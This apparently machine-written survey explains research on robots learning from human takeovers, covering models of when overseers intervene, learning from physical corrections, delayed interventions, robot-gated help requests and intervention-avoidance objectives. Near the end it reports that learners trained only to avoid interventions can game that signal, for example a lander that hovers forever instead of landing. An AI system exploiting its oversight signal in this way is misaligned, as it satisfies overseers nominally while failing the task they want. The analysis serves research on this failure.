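Let π_h be the overseer's own policy, π̂ their mental model of the robot, and c the cost of intervening. For a preferred action a, the probability of an intervention in state s is

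Φ(Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) over the actions a′ that π̂ predicts − c).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. The full model averages this probability over the actions that π_h might choose.

The learner doesn't know Q, but Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the overseer chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), as in Jeon and colleagues' formula. The difference in Q between two actions then equals the difference in their log probabilities under π_h. The model therefore needs only the two policies, and no reward or value function.

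Suppose that, at some point in the drift, the overseer would steer left with probability 0.9 and go straight with probability 0.1, and that c = 1. If they expect the car to go straight, steering left is better than going straight by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2. The chance of a takeover is then 0.9 × Φ(1.2) + 0.1 × Φ(−1), or about 81%. If they expect the car to steer left by itself, the chance falls to about 14%. If they expect it to go straight but c is 3, the chance is about 19%. The car's position and the overseer's preferences are the same in all three cases.

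MILE trains two neural networks, one for the mental model and one for the policy. The policy network serves both as the learner's new policy and as the estimate of π_h, so the learner aims to drive as the overseer would. For continuous actions, training uses two losses with equal weight:

- The intervention loss compares the predicted chance of a takeover with whether one happened. It covers every step and updates both networks.
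- The policy loss is the negative log-probability that the policy gives to the overseer's actions. It covers only the steps on which the overseer was driving, and it updates only the policy.

In the corridor log, the intervention loss covers all sixty steps and the policy loss covers steps 41 to 50. At step 10, the intervention loss is low if the policy rates what the overseer expected the car to do about as highly as its own preferred action. When the overseer does not intervene, the loss therefore moves the policy towards behaviour that the overseer expected and allowed. At such a step, IWR and Sirius instead copy the action the learner actually took. After training, MILE discards the mental model and keeps only the policy.

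The intervention loss is ambiguous at step 35. Training can fit the overseer's inaction by making the policy more tolerant of going straight or by making the mental model predict a left turn that didn't happen, and the log doesn't show which is right. In their work with a real robot, Korkmaz and Bıyık reduced this ambiguity by showing each person three runs of the initial policy and starting the mental model from the same runs. They also set c by hand for each task, so MILE doesn't infer how burdensome a particular person finds intervening.

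### How well MILE works

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a simulated lunar lander and three simulated arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After a single round of 15 episodes, MILE had or tied for the best result on every task. HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius matched it on the lander, and RLIF matched it on the peg. The other methods trained until they had as many interventions as MILE.

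MILE then ran for 20 rounds of one episode each on the drawer and peg tasks. Within ten rounds, it matched the success rate of the expert that supplied the interventions, and it later exceeded that rate. A learner that only copies corrections would have had difficulty doing so.

Two experimental conditions favoured MILE in both results. The simulated overseer decided when to intervene using MILE's own model, so the method's assumptions about people were correct by construction. The competing methods also normally start with expert demonstrations, which they did not have here. When given demonstrations on the drawer task, the copying methods became competitive with MILE, though they levelled off at about the expert's success rate.

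The real-robot test avoids the first problem because a person provided the interventions. The robot had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole with very little clearance. Its initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, could not complete the task. MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three new runs each, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius improved little, if at all.

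In a further study, ten people supervised the same task and intervened about 30 to 40% of the time. MILE's model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no intervention, which would be right about 60 to 70% of the time at those rates. This is direct evidence that the model describes something about real overseers, but it comes from one short task and from people who had just watched the robot's typical failures.

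Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state, so it cannot fully represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. They also assume the overseer's mental model is accurate. The corridor overseer may have violated both assumptions by waiting through the drift and wrongly expecting the car to correct itself.

### Learning from a push

Research on physical contact between people and robots had already used interventions as evidence about goals. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug too high above a table and a person pushes the arm down. Many arms yield to the push and then return to the planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argue that the push shows the robot's objective is wrong, and that the robot should therefore change how it does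 the rest of the task.

They write the objective as a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to the table, minus a penalty for human effort. The person knows the right weights and the robot doesn't. When the person pushes, the robot does the following:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, to estimate the path the person wanted.
2. It adds up each feature along the planned path and along the bent path.
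3. It changes each weight by a constant α times the difference between the two totals.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and continues the task.

Suppose the weights are 0.2 for closeness to the table and 0.5 for keeping the mug upright, and α is 0.1. The planned path totals 3 for closeness and 8 for uprightness, and the bent path totals 7 and 8. The weight for closeness rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6, and the weight for uprightness stays at 0.5. Because the robot has learned an objective, it will also keep the mug low over a second table.

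However, people rarely push in exactly one direction. If the same push also tips the mug and lowers the second total to 6, the weight for keeping the mug upright falls to 0.3, as if the person cared less about spills. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by assuming that a person means to change one feature at a time. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which here is closeness to the table.

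Bajcsy and colleagues compared the learning robot with a spring-like one in a study with ten people. Participants had to keep a cup upright, keep it close to a table, or keep it away from a laptop. With the learning robot, they pushed less hard and for less time, and the robot's path was closer to the desired one. They rated how well each robot understood them on a seven-point scale, giving the learning robot 5.1 and the other 1.7. Participants found the learning robot no easier to predict, which could matter for a method like MILE that depends on what the overseer expects.

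The robot's task was simpler than one would think from the scores. The researchers chose the objective for each task and showed it to the participants. The robot had to weigh only two features, including the one that needed correcting.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train neural networks to assign rewards to states, which removes the need for a list of features. They train the networks to score each correction higher than the part of the robot's path it replaced, and higher than slightly altered versions of the correction. The first comparison treats the correction as a judgment of the robot, and the second treats it as a demonstration to match.

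For each comparison, the loss is −log of the probability that Jeon and colleagues' formula assigns to the person's choice, with β = 1. If the correction scores 2, the robot's original movement 1 and an altered version 2, the loss is 0.31 for the comparison with the original and 0.69 for the comparison with the altered version. Training would mainly lower the altered version's score relative to the correction's. The robot then plans a path that maximizes the learned reward, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

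In a study with 15 people, each of whom taught one of three tasks in six interactions, this method came closer to the intended movement than two other reward-learning methods on every task. It was significantly better than human-gated copying on only one task. The study doesn't isolate the value of interpreting corrections this way, because participants in the copying condition chose to give only full demonstrations.

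### When the model of the person is wrong

The main danger of this approach is that a wrong model of the person can lead to confident mistakes. Suppose the corridor overseer loses 4 points by taking over, but the learner assumes they lose only 1. After ten steps of inaction, the learner would put the probability that the overseer wants the middle at about one in 75 million, when the correct value would have given about 5%. One later takeover would do little to change that estimate.

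The person's real goal may also be missing from the learner's list of possible goals. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this. Bayesian methods compare the listed goals with one another and do not test whether any of them is right.

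Mehta and Losey show the effect in experiments with simulated people. When the robot was given every relevant feature, feature-based methods did as well as Mehta and Losey's neural network or better. The researchers then removed one feature, leaving only the robot's distance from the goal. One of the feature-based methods treated every correction as information about that distance, and the neural network did better on two of the three tasks.

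A learner's mistakes about how people choose can be just as harmful. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a simulated person deviates from rational choice with learners that always assume the person follows the standard exponential formula. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. A learner that assumes the standard formula concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

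Not every error has such consequences. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some mistakes about which options the person had are harmful, while others cause no expected loss. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions they consider reasonable under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Under those conditions, improving the model reliably improves the inferred reward.

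Bobu and colleagues propose that the learner estimate β together with the goal. If a person's behaviour looks almost random under every goal on the list, β will be low, and the learner should change its behaviour very little. But they note that a wrong goal can sometimes explain the behaviour well, and the corridor is such a case. Ten steps of inaction are what the learner expects from someone who only wants to avoid contact. With the assumed cost of 1, the ten steps have a probability of 4.4% under that goal at β = 1 and 0.16% at β = 0.1. The learner would therefore become more confident in its model when it should doubt it.

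Researchers who model the overseer can reply that fixed labelling rules also rest on unstated assumptions about people. Losey and colleagues show that treating a person's pushes on a robot as disturbances amounts to assuming that the person pushes at random. EIL's fixed labels similarly rest on the assumptions that trouble starts a set number of steps before every takeover and that the overseer approved of everything earlier.

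This reply shows that fixed rules are no more neutral than explicit models of the overseer, but it doesn't show that the two are equally risky. If Sirius's window is too long, the only harm is that the learner ignores some good steps. A learner that updates its beliefs about the overseer can become more certain of the same mistake with every step. The advantage of an explicit model is that researchers can test it against people's behaviour and replace it if it fails. Teegavarapu and colleagues, for example, propose a model in which the chance of an intervention depends on recent progress, not just on the current state.

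## When people intervene and how well they correct

The progress model comes from a study of how people supervised a robot that was still learning. Every interpretation of the corridor log requires an assumption about when people intervene or how well they correct the robot.

### Eight people supervising a simulated arm

Teegavarapu and colleagues recruited eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots. Each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three object-handling tasks by reinforcement learning, which gave 24 training runs. The participants watched the arm from two camera angles and took over with a 3D mouse. The runs contained about 2,000 episodes and 200,000 steps, and people controlled about 40,000 of the steps.

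To judge individual steps, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and estimated its value function, V*. The only reward was 1 for success, so V* mainly reflects how far away success is. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value is about 0.90 ten steps from success and about 0.37 a hundred steps away.

They then compared the takeovers with the rest of the log. The quality of the robot's current action hardly differed between the two, but the change in V* over the preceding steps did. People tended to take over after a stretch in which V* had levelled off or fallen. This held for every participant and every task.

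The corridor example shows why judging actions one at a time can be misleading. At step 30, going straight is only slightly worse than steering left, because the car could still turn at step 31 and lose almost nothing. The same is true at step 31 and most later steps. None of these actions is bad enough to provoke a takeover by itself, but together they bring the car to within twenty centimetres of the wall. If an overseer responds to the whole stretch, letting a step pass doesn't mean they approved of it.

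The set-up may have favoured this result. According to the appendix, participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. If their instructions used similar words, the finding partly reflects those instructions. Participants could also wait safely because a simulated arm can't hurt anyone, whereas a safety driver on a real road might react to one bad turn of the wheel.

### The progress rule

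Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into an intervention rule for simulated overseers. The overseer takes over with a higher probability if

V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ,

and with a lower probability otherwise. Here k is the number of steps the overseer looks back, and δ is the least progress they accept. A search over the human data gave k = 9 and δ = −0.158 as the best single setting for all tasks and participants.

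Suppose the corridor's value falls from 0.70 at step 25 to 0.50 at step 34. The change of −0.20 is below δ, so a takeover becomes more likely. If the value had stayed at 0.70, the change would be 0 and the car would not count as stalled under the rule. The fitted rule therefore describes people who respond more to setbacks than to a lack of progress, although the researchers present it as a model of stalled progress.

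On held-out human data, the rule caught 60.6% of the real interventions, compared with 44.9% for the rule based on the current action. Only 17.5% of its predictions were right, compared with 11.4% for the other rule. It also needs V*, which nobody has for a task that a robot is only beginning to learn, so it is mainly useful in simulated experiments.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether simulated overseers rank learning algorithms in the same order as people do. They used the later experiment, in which four people supervised six algorithms on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs. They ranked the algorithms by final success rate, then repeated the experiment with simulated overseers that intervened according to the progress rule, according to the action-based rule, or at random times. The ranking from the progress rule had a Spearman's rank correlation of 1.0 with the human ranking, where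 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The rankings from the other two methods matched the human ranking less closely.

Six algorithms can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck, but it is still weak evidence. Two of the six were versions of the researchers' own method. Two others failed to learn within the allotted steps, so their order at the bottom is nearly arbitrary, and swapping two adjacent algorithms would have lowered the correlation to 0.94. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the algorithms are.

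With simulated overseers, HG-DAgger looked better under the action-based rule, while a reinforcement learning method looked better under random timing. A comparison of learning algorithms can therefore depend on which intervention rule the experimenter chose.

### What the corrections were worth

Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured how far each takeover moved the arm towards success. A score of 1 means that the arm came one step closer to success for each step the person controlled it, which is the reference policy's pace. People were slower than this in 83.0% of takeovers, and in 30.1% of all takeovers the arm ended further from success than it started.

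A slow correction can still be better than what the robot was about to do. For each participant, the researchers measured how often the person's action had a higher value than the robot's in the same state. The share ranged from 51.8% to 69.9%, so by this measure even the best participant did not improve on the robot in about three out of ten corrections.

These scores may understate how well people corrected, because they all depend on a learned value function that may be unreliable in awkward states the reference policy seldom visits. The earlier figure of 3.16 for the delay caused by intervention actions is probably also too high, though people may have been clumsy. It is calculated as if the reference policy takes over again after one human action, and one short action should rarely triple the time to the goal unless the person drops the object or has nearly finished.

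In states where people had intervened, the finished policy chose actions with higher estimated values than the human actions, although both succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues think that people and the policy had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. Similar success rates don't prove this, because the human actions could have had lower values just from being slower. If they are right, more skilled overseers won't solve one problem with copying. A policy that minimizes squared error on a mixture of left and right grasps may aim between them and miss the object.

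### Takeovers that come late

A person who waits for the learner's performance to decline will correct it after its first mistake, sometimes long after. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) examines how this delay affects learning and lists several causes. The overseer may be distracted, small errors may become visible only once they have added up, or the overseer may come to trust the learner to recover as it improves.

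One model gives every action a cost, c*(s, a), that only the overseer knows. The overseer takes over when the total cost of the last w steps exceeds a threshold α. An attentive overseer has a low threshold, and a distracted or trusting one has a high threshold. A single disastrous action can exceed either threshold immediately.

Suppose the cost in the corridor is 0.1 at step 26, 0.2 at step 27, and so on up to 1.5 at step 40. The running total is 1.5 after step 30 and 12 after step 40. An overseer with α = 1 takes the wheel at step 31, when the car has barely left the middle, while one with α = 11 waits until step 41. Both would judge the drift unacceptable, but only the first would show the learner how to correct it early.

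When a person intervenes late, more steps lie between the first mistake and the takeover, so it is harder to tell which steps were at fault. The window of steps that EIL treats as bad has to grow to include that mistake, and it then also includes many harmless steps. When Zhu and colleagues treated the last 30 steps before a takeover as bad, EIL performed poorly.

Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), compares whole segments of driving instead of labelling steps. It ranks a segment that ended in a takeover as more costly than one that did not, provided that the overseer's threshold was at least as high for the first segment as for the second. In the corridor, the drift must have cost more than 11, so it was worse than a stretch without a takeover under a threshold of 1, which can have cost at most 1. LfDI does not compare the drift with a stretch without a takeover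 under a threshold of 20, because that stretch might have cost 15. LfDI therefore gives less weight to an overseer's inaction when they were paying less attention.

A neural network then learns a cost c(s, a) that agrees with these rankings. The probability that one segment is worse than another has the same exponential form as Jeon and colleagues' choice formula, with each segment's total cost in place of a reward. If two segments have totals of 3 and 1, the probability that the first is worse is 0.88. Training adjusts the costs to make the rankings more likely. Driving straight down the middle occurs in both kinds of segment, so raising its cost does little to separate them. Heading for the wall occurs mostly in segments that end in a takeover, so its cost rises. The method can therefore find the harmful steps within a long window if the log is varied enough.

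Because rankings alone proved too weak, Zhu and colleagues also add small random changes to the expert's actions and train the network to give each altered action a penalty equal to the size of the change. They then train the policy to keep its learned penalty low in every state and to match the expert wherever the expert was driving.

LfDI also requires the overseer to label how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 to 4, either at the time or afterwards. A label of 1 means the learner had made a minor mistake, 2 that it would have crashed within about ten steps, 3 that it needed rescuing immediately, and 4 that it had crashed or could no longer be rescued.

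Human experts supervised the learner in three simulated driving tasks. In the table, a run failed if the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: failed | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failed | Intersection: completed | Intersection: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
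| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |

The advantage is large on the highway, where the experts had intervened more than 2,200 times, and small at the intersection. LfDI also trained on additional unsupervised runs, with crashes labelled automatically, but without them it still covered 833 units of distance on the highway, compared with 928 with them. The experts' own reports of how late they had intervened mattered more. During the experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave the experts a target threshold that rose as the learner improved. When they used this target instead of the experts' reports, the distance fell to 706.

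Some of the delay was deliberate, because the target was rising. The experimenters also saw unplanned delays, in which experts sometimes failed to react in time, waited to see whether the car would recover, or took control too late to prevent a crash. These observations support the general picture that people wait before intervening, but they come from a simple two-dimensional simulator, not real vehicles.

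In the clearest test of delay, a program rather than a person supervised a simulated humanoid and intervened when the learner's accumulated deviation from an expert policy passed a threshold. Given the same amount of expert data, HG-DAgger's average reward was 4,165 with prompt interventions, 3,714 with moderately delayed ones and 3,343 with badly delayed ones. Late corrections helped less even though the expert performed them perfectly. In the same environment, LfDI raised the average reward for badly delayed interventions only to 3,863, although the program followed the accumulated-error rule that LfDI assumes.

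### Corrections as hints for a learner with its own reward

If corrections are often late and clumsy, the learner could treat them as suggestions and use a separate task reward to decide which ones to keep. The reward can be as simple as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, perhaps from an image classifier that recognizes a completed task. A person then has to provide examples of success but doesn't have to define good driving.

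Several such methods build on HIL-SERL, a system for training real robots with human help. As Teegavarapu and colleagues describe it, a person can take over at any time, and the computer stores their steps alongside the robot's. An off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on all of these steps. It treats corrections like any other step, raising their value if they lead to success and lowering it if they don't.

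Learning from a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode makes few assumptions about people, but it can be slow because the critic, the network that estimates Q, needs many updates before its estimates for earlier steps reflect that reward. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the reward-based method HIL-SERL failed under their four supervisors, as did RLIF, although they credit HIL-SERL with strong results on real robots elsewhere.

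*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives corrections more influence while the learner still needs them. When a person takes over, the computer stores both the person's action and the one the learner had proposed. In addition to ordinary reinforcement learning, training moves the policy toward the person's action and away from the rejected one. A learned weight between 0 and 1, called the preference gate, controls the strength of this added training in each state.

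In states where someone intervened, the gate's target is

σ(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, learner's current action)),

where σ is again the logistic function. If the two actions have values of 0.8 and 0.2, the target is σ(0.6), or about 0.65. Once the learner finds an action worth 1.0, the target falls to σ(−0.2), or about 0.45. In states without an intervention, training pushes the gate towards 0.

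With a single reward of 1 for success, values mostly lie between 0 and 1, so the gate's target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. Even a correction that the learner has clearly surpassed therefore keeps some influence. Varying the gate still seems to help. In a bell-pressing task, the robot succeeded 100% of the time with the learned gate, compared with 76% with a constant gate of 0.5.

Mo and colleagues tested OHP-RL on a real arm. SiLRI, one of the competing methods, combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the interventions.

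| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

In a second test on the sandbag task, the operator only moved the arm away from danger, without guiding it towards the goal. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. This fairly directly supports treating corrections as hints, since the two methods had done about equally well when the corrections were good.

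### Why a bonus for corrections needs two critics

Q-OIL, which Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their human study, gives the learner a simpler hint by adding a bonus b to the reward for every step on which the person was in control. The learner then tries actions like the person's before it has learned whether they lead to success. An additional loss with a small weight, about 0.1, trains it to copy the corrections directly.

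With an ordinary critic, the bonus would do serious harm by rewarding the learner for needing help, because the steps that led to the takeover would inherit the bonus, just as they inherit the penalty in RLIF. Suppose b = 1 and γ = 0.9. The first bonus, at step 41, adds 0.9⁵, or 0.59, at step 36, and the nine bonuses after it raise the total there to 3.85. If reaching the end of the corridor at step 60 earns a reward of 1, that adds only 0.08 at step 36, which is all a car that stayed in the middle would receive.

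Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which train towards these targets:

- The task critic, Q_task(s, a), trains towards r + γ Q_task(s′, a′).
- The optimistic critic, Q_opt(s, a), trains towards r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′) on the person's steps, and towards the same target without b on all other steps.

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. The policy is trained to maximize Q_opt. Both targets use the task critic for everything after the current step, so each bonus counts only once and does not propagate to earlier steps.

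| Step | In control | Bonus included with one critic | Bonus included with two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | learner | 3.85 | 0 |
| 40 | learner | 5.86 | 0 |
| 41 | overseer | 6.51 | 1 |
| 50 | overseer | 1.00 | 1 |
| 51 | learner | 0 | 0 |

RLIF penalizes step 40, whereas Q-OIL adds a bonus to steps 41 to 50 and uses only the task reward to evaluate step 40. As the learner improves and people intervene less, a smaller share of the steps in the data has a bonus, so the task reward should come to dominate.

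Teegavarapu and colleagues tried bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation. With two critics, the success rate stayed about the same over this range, but with one critic it fell as the bonus grew. In a small grid world, the single critic spread high values over every square that the learner had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck.

Q-OIL outperformed the other methods with the four human supervisors. On a real arm with one supervisor, its success rates were 10 to 50% higher than the alternatives, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. The team also used it to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on two tasks for a two-armed robot. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials, while with the same method without the bonus it never did. It succeeded at pouring coffee beans in 70% of trials with Q-OIL and 30% without the bonus,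 but each rate comes from only ten trials.

In simulations with a perfect overseer, HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest overseers, as one would expect from a method that treats corrections as hints.

These methods use the task reward to judge whether a correction is good, but the reward may omit what the person cared about. In Mo and colleagues' bell task, the operator wanted the arm to come down from above so that it wouldn't knock the bell over. A policy trained without the preference term tended to move sideways close to the bell, because the reward depended only on whether the bell rang. A learner that drops a correction as soon as it finds a quicker route to the reward may therefore also ignore the person's reason for making it.

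### When the machine requests the takeover

Suppose that the car in the corridor log had asked for help at step 41, instead of a person deciding to step in. The correction would be just as useful, but its timing would reflect the learner's uncertainty or its estimated risk of failure more than a person's disapproval. The fifty other steps may contain no human judgment, because the overseer could have been doing something else.

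The earlier methods are unsuitable for this log. RLIF would penalize the step before the alarm, so the learner would be trained to avoid alarms whether or not the driving was bad. EIL would mark steps 1 to 25 as good enough although nobody had watched them. The robot-gated methods in this section avoid these problems by training their policies only on human actions.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines two reasons for a robot to ask for help, novelty and risk. It measures novelty by how much the actions of several separately trained policies differ, much as HG-DAgger measures doubt. Risk is 1 minus a critic's estimate of the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. A robot threading a ring over a peg may have seen the situation many times and still be likely to fail, and novelty alone would miss that risk.

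The designer sets a budget instead of choosing thresholds by hand. With a budget of 1%, the robot hands control to the person when novelty or risk is higher than in 99% of the states it has visited. It takes control back when its proposed action is close to the person's and risk is below the median. The stricter condition for taking control back makes takeovers longer but less frequent. Hoque and colleagues prefer this because each switch takes up the person's time. If a switch takes ten steps of attention, four takeovers of five actions take 4 × (10 + 5) = 60 steps, while one takeover of twenty actions takes 30.

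On a simulated ring-and-peg task, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. However, people performed about twice as many actions per successful training episode with ThriftyDAgger (43.6 against 20.3), so better-timed interventions may not explain the whole difference. Removing either the novelty or the risk criterion from ThriftyDAgger reduced its successes to 49.

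Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks while the person played a card-matching game between requests for help. With HG-DAgger, they completed 5.1, even though the person only had to watch. If people struggle to watch three robots, the absence of an intervention on any one of them in a human-gated log is weak evidence of approval.

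Uncertainty is also a poor guide to when a person would have stepped in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from a driving simulator. A gate based on uncertainty did not trigger a request for help when the car in front suddenly turned right, then triggered one on a bend that the learner could handle.

AIM learns when the car should ask for help from takeovers that the human starts in the first two episodes. It trains a function towards −1 for the expert's action in a state, and towards +1 for the learner's action if the two differ by more than a set amount. It also trains the function on the learner's own driving, like a value function, so that the score can rise before a mistake. The car asks for help when the score is among the highest 5% for the states it has visited. As the learner comes to act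 like the expert, fewer of its actions get high scores.

With 2,000 steps of expert attention, AIM reached a success rate of 82% in the driving simulator, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 61% for HG-DAgger and 84% for the expert. HG-DAgger's overseer has to watch every step, and each watched step counts as attention, so HG-DAgger had only 2,000 steps of practice, while AIM had about 7,700.

Cai and colleagues used trained neural networks as experts, which intervened whenever the learner's action differed enough from their own. AIM learned this rule well. But Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants did not intervene this way, so a gate that predicts disagreement over single actions may not predict when a real person would take over.

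Researchers have also recently studied which takeover time produces the most useful data. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) monitor the internal features that a vision-language-action model passes to the part that generates movements. They find the main directions in which these features vary during successful demonstrations. The robot asks for help when too much of the current feature vector lies outside those directions, and the expert then finishes the episode.

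The expert didn't choose when to take over, but their first movements are evidence of whether the timing was right, and the threshold for later episodes changes accordingly. If the expert begins by undoing what the robot has just done, the request came too late and the threshold goes down. If the robot would have acted as the expert did, the request came too early and the threshold goes up.

In a simulated drawer task, Zhao and colleagues compared fixed takeover times while keeping the number of expert actions in training the same. The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert took over at step 80. After an early takeover, many of the expert's actions demonstrated movements that the robot could already perform. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that delay is harmful, because even their fastest overseer waited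 for an error. The best time to take over seems to be when the learner reaches the part it can't do, or shortly before.

TimelyDAgger produced the most successful policy in 13 of 15 simulated settings. In all of them, a program acted as the expert and a rule that waited for a failure simulated human-gated timing, so the comparison provides little evidence about attentive people. TimelyDAgger also did best on a real cable-insertion task, but the published rates come from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials.

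*Reward-DAgger*, by Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), comes closest to the progress rule for people. A pretrained model uses the robot's camera images and the task instruction to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot requests help if progress drops sharply within a short window, as might happen when it drops an object, or shows no clear upward trend over a longer one, as might happen when it keeps missing a grasp.

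Li and colleagues tested the gate on four simulated tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed episodes in which the gate requested help and the share of successful episodes in which it did not. The best settings scored at least 0.96 on every task, higher than any of the five alternatives, including ThriftyDAgger. They then used one setting, chosen in simulation, unchanged for four tasks on a real robot. Balanced accuracy measures how well the gate detects failure, not whether a person would have intervened at the same time.

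The two could differ in the corridor. The car keeps moving towards the far end while it drifts, so a model that measures progress by distance travelled would give it a rising score until step 40. The model might trigger a request for help only after the car had stopped against the wall.

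## Whether avoiding interventions is enough to learn the task

Suppose the corridor car learns to stop in the middle of the corridor and stay there. It never comes near a wall, so an overseer who takes over only to prevent collisions has no reason to intervene. RLIF would give this car a total reward of 0, which is the highest possible and the same as a car would get for driving to the end.

Pronovost and colleagues produced this kind of failure in Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft must touch down gently on a landing area. A simulated overseer stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A learner that tried only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

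Pronovost and colleagues argue that methods like RLIF work only if the overseer's interventions happen to rule out every poor policy, and that earlier work relied on this without stating it. This criticism is partly unfair to Luo and colleagues, who explicitly assume in their proof that the overseer is more likely to intervene on bad actions than on acceptable ones in every state. An overseer who cares only about the last few metres of a descent doesn't meet that condition. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether real overseers would also intervene when a machine does nothing useful.

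### From single steps to whole policies

The argument starts with a policy's state-action visitation, which is the share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s, with early steps counting more:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the lander hovers for one step, descends for one step and then rests on the ground forever. Its shares are 0.1 for hovering, 0.09 for descending and 0.81 for resting. A lander that hovers forever has a share of 1 for hovering.

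Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the overseer intervenes on action a in state s. The expected intervention rate is then

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. This is a linear function of the shares, because it multiplies each one by a fixed number and adds up the results. If one policy has a rate of 0.04 and another has a rate of 0, a visitation halfway between theirs has a rate of 0.02.

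If policies may choose at random, the visitations they can produce form a polytope, a flat-sided solid that may have many dimensions. A linear function on a polytope is lowest at a single corner or along a whole edge or side. Pronovost and colleagues call the set of points where it is lowest the minimal-intervention face. If landing gently and hovering both have a rate of 0, so does every mixture of the two, and all of them lie on this face. A learner that avoids interventions will end up somewhere on the face, but its objective doesn't favour any point there over another.

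### How much the interventions leave open

Pronovost and colleagues measure informativeness by how much the true reward, r\*, can vary across the face:

sup Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) r\*(s, a),

where the supremum (the largest value) is over all pairs of visitations d and d′ on the face. The result is the difference in average reward between the best and worst policies that have the fewest interventions. A *smaller* number therefore means more informative interventions. If it is 0.05, any policy on the face is within 0.05 of the best one there.

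Suppose the lander receives a reward of 1 for each step it rests on the ground and 0 otherwise, again with γ = 0.9. The best policy descends at once and earns an average of 0.9, while hovering earns 0. If the overseer stops only fast descents, both policies are on the face and the gap is 0.9.

At one extreme, an overseer stops every action that differs from the best one. The face shrinks to a single point, the best policy's visitation, and the gap is 0, so avoiding interventions is enough to learn the task. At the other extreme, an overseer stops only one bad action in one state. Almost any policy can avoid that action, so the face contains many policies, including many useless ones.

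The face can also exclude actions that the overseer does not stop. If the lander dives so fast that it can no longer brake in time, the overseer will have to stop it later, so no policy on the face includes the dive. Hovering does not force a later stop.

An overseer who wants the lander to land may still let it hover if they judge one action at a time. In most of their experiments, Pronovost and colleagues use a rule that stops the learner if its action is worse than the best action by more than a threshold B in long-term value. Suppose a good landing is worth 200 points and a step of hovering only postpones it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that step lowers the value by 1%, or 2 points. An overseer with B = 1 would stop the lander, but one with B = 3 would allow every such step, so the lander could hover indefinitely.

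Luo and colleagues' guarantee allows for this loss. If the overseer tolerates a shortfall of δ = 2 and the lander hovers at every step, so ε = 1, the guarantee's last term, δε/(1 − γ), is 2 × 1/0.01 = 200 points, the whole value of the landing.

### RIFT: using the prior policy to choose

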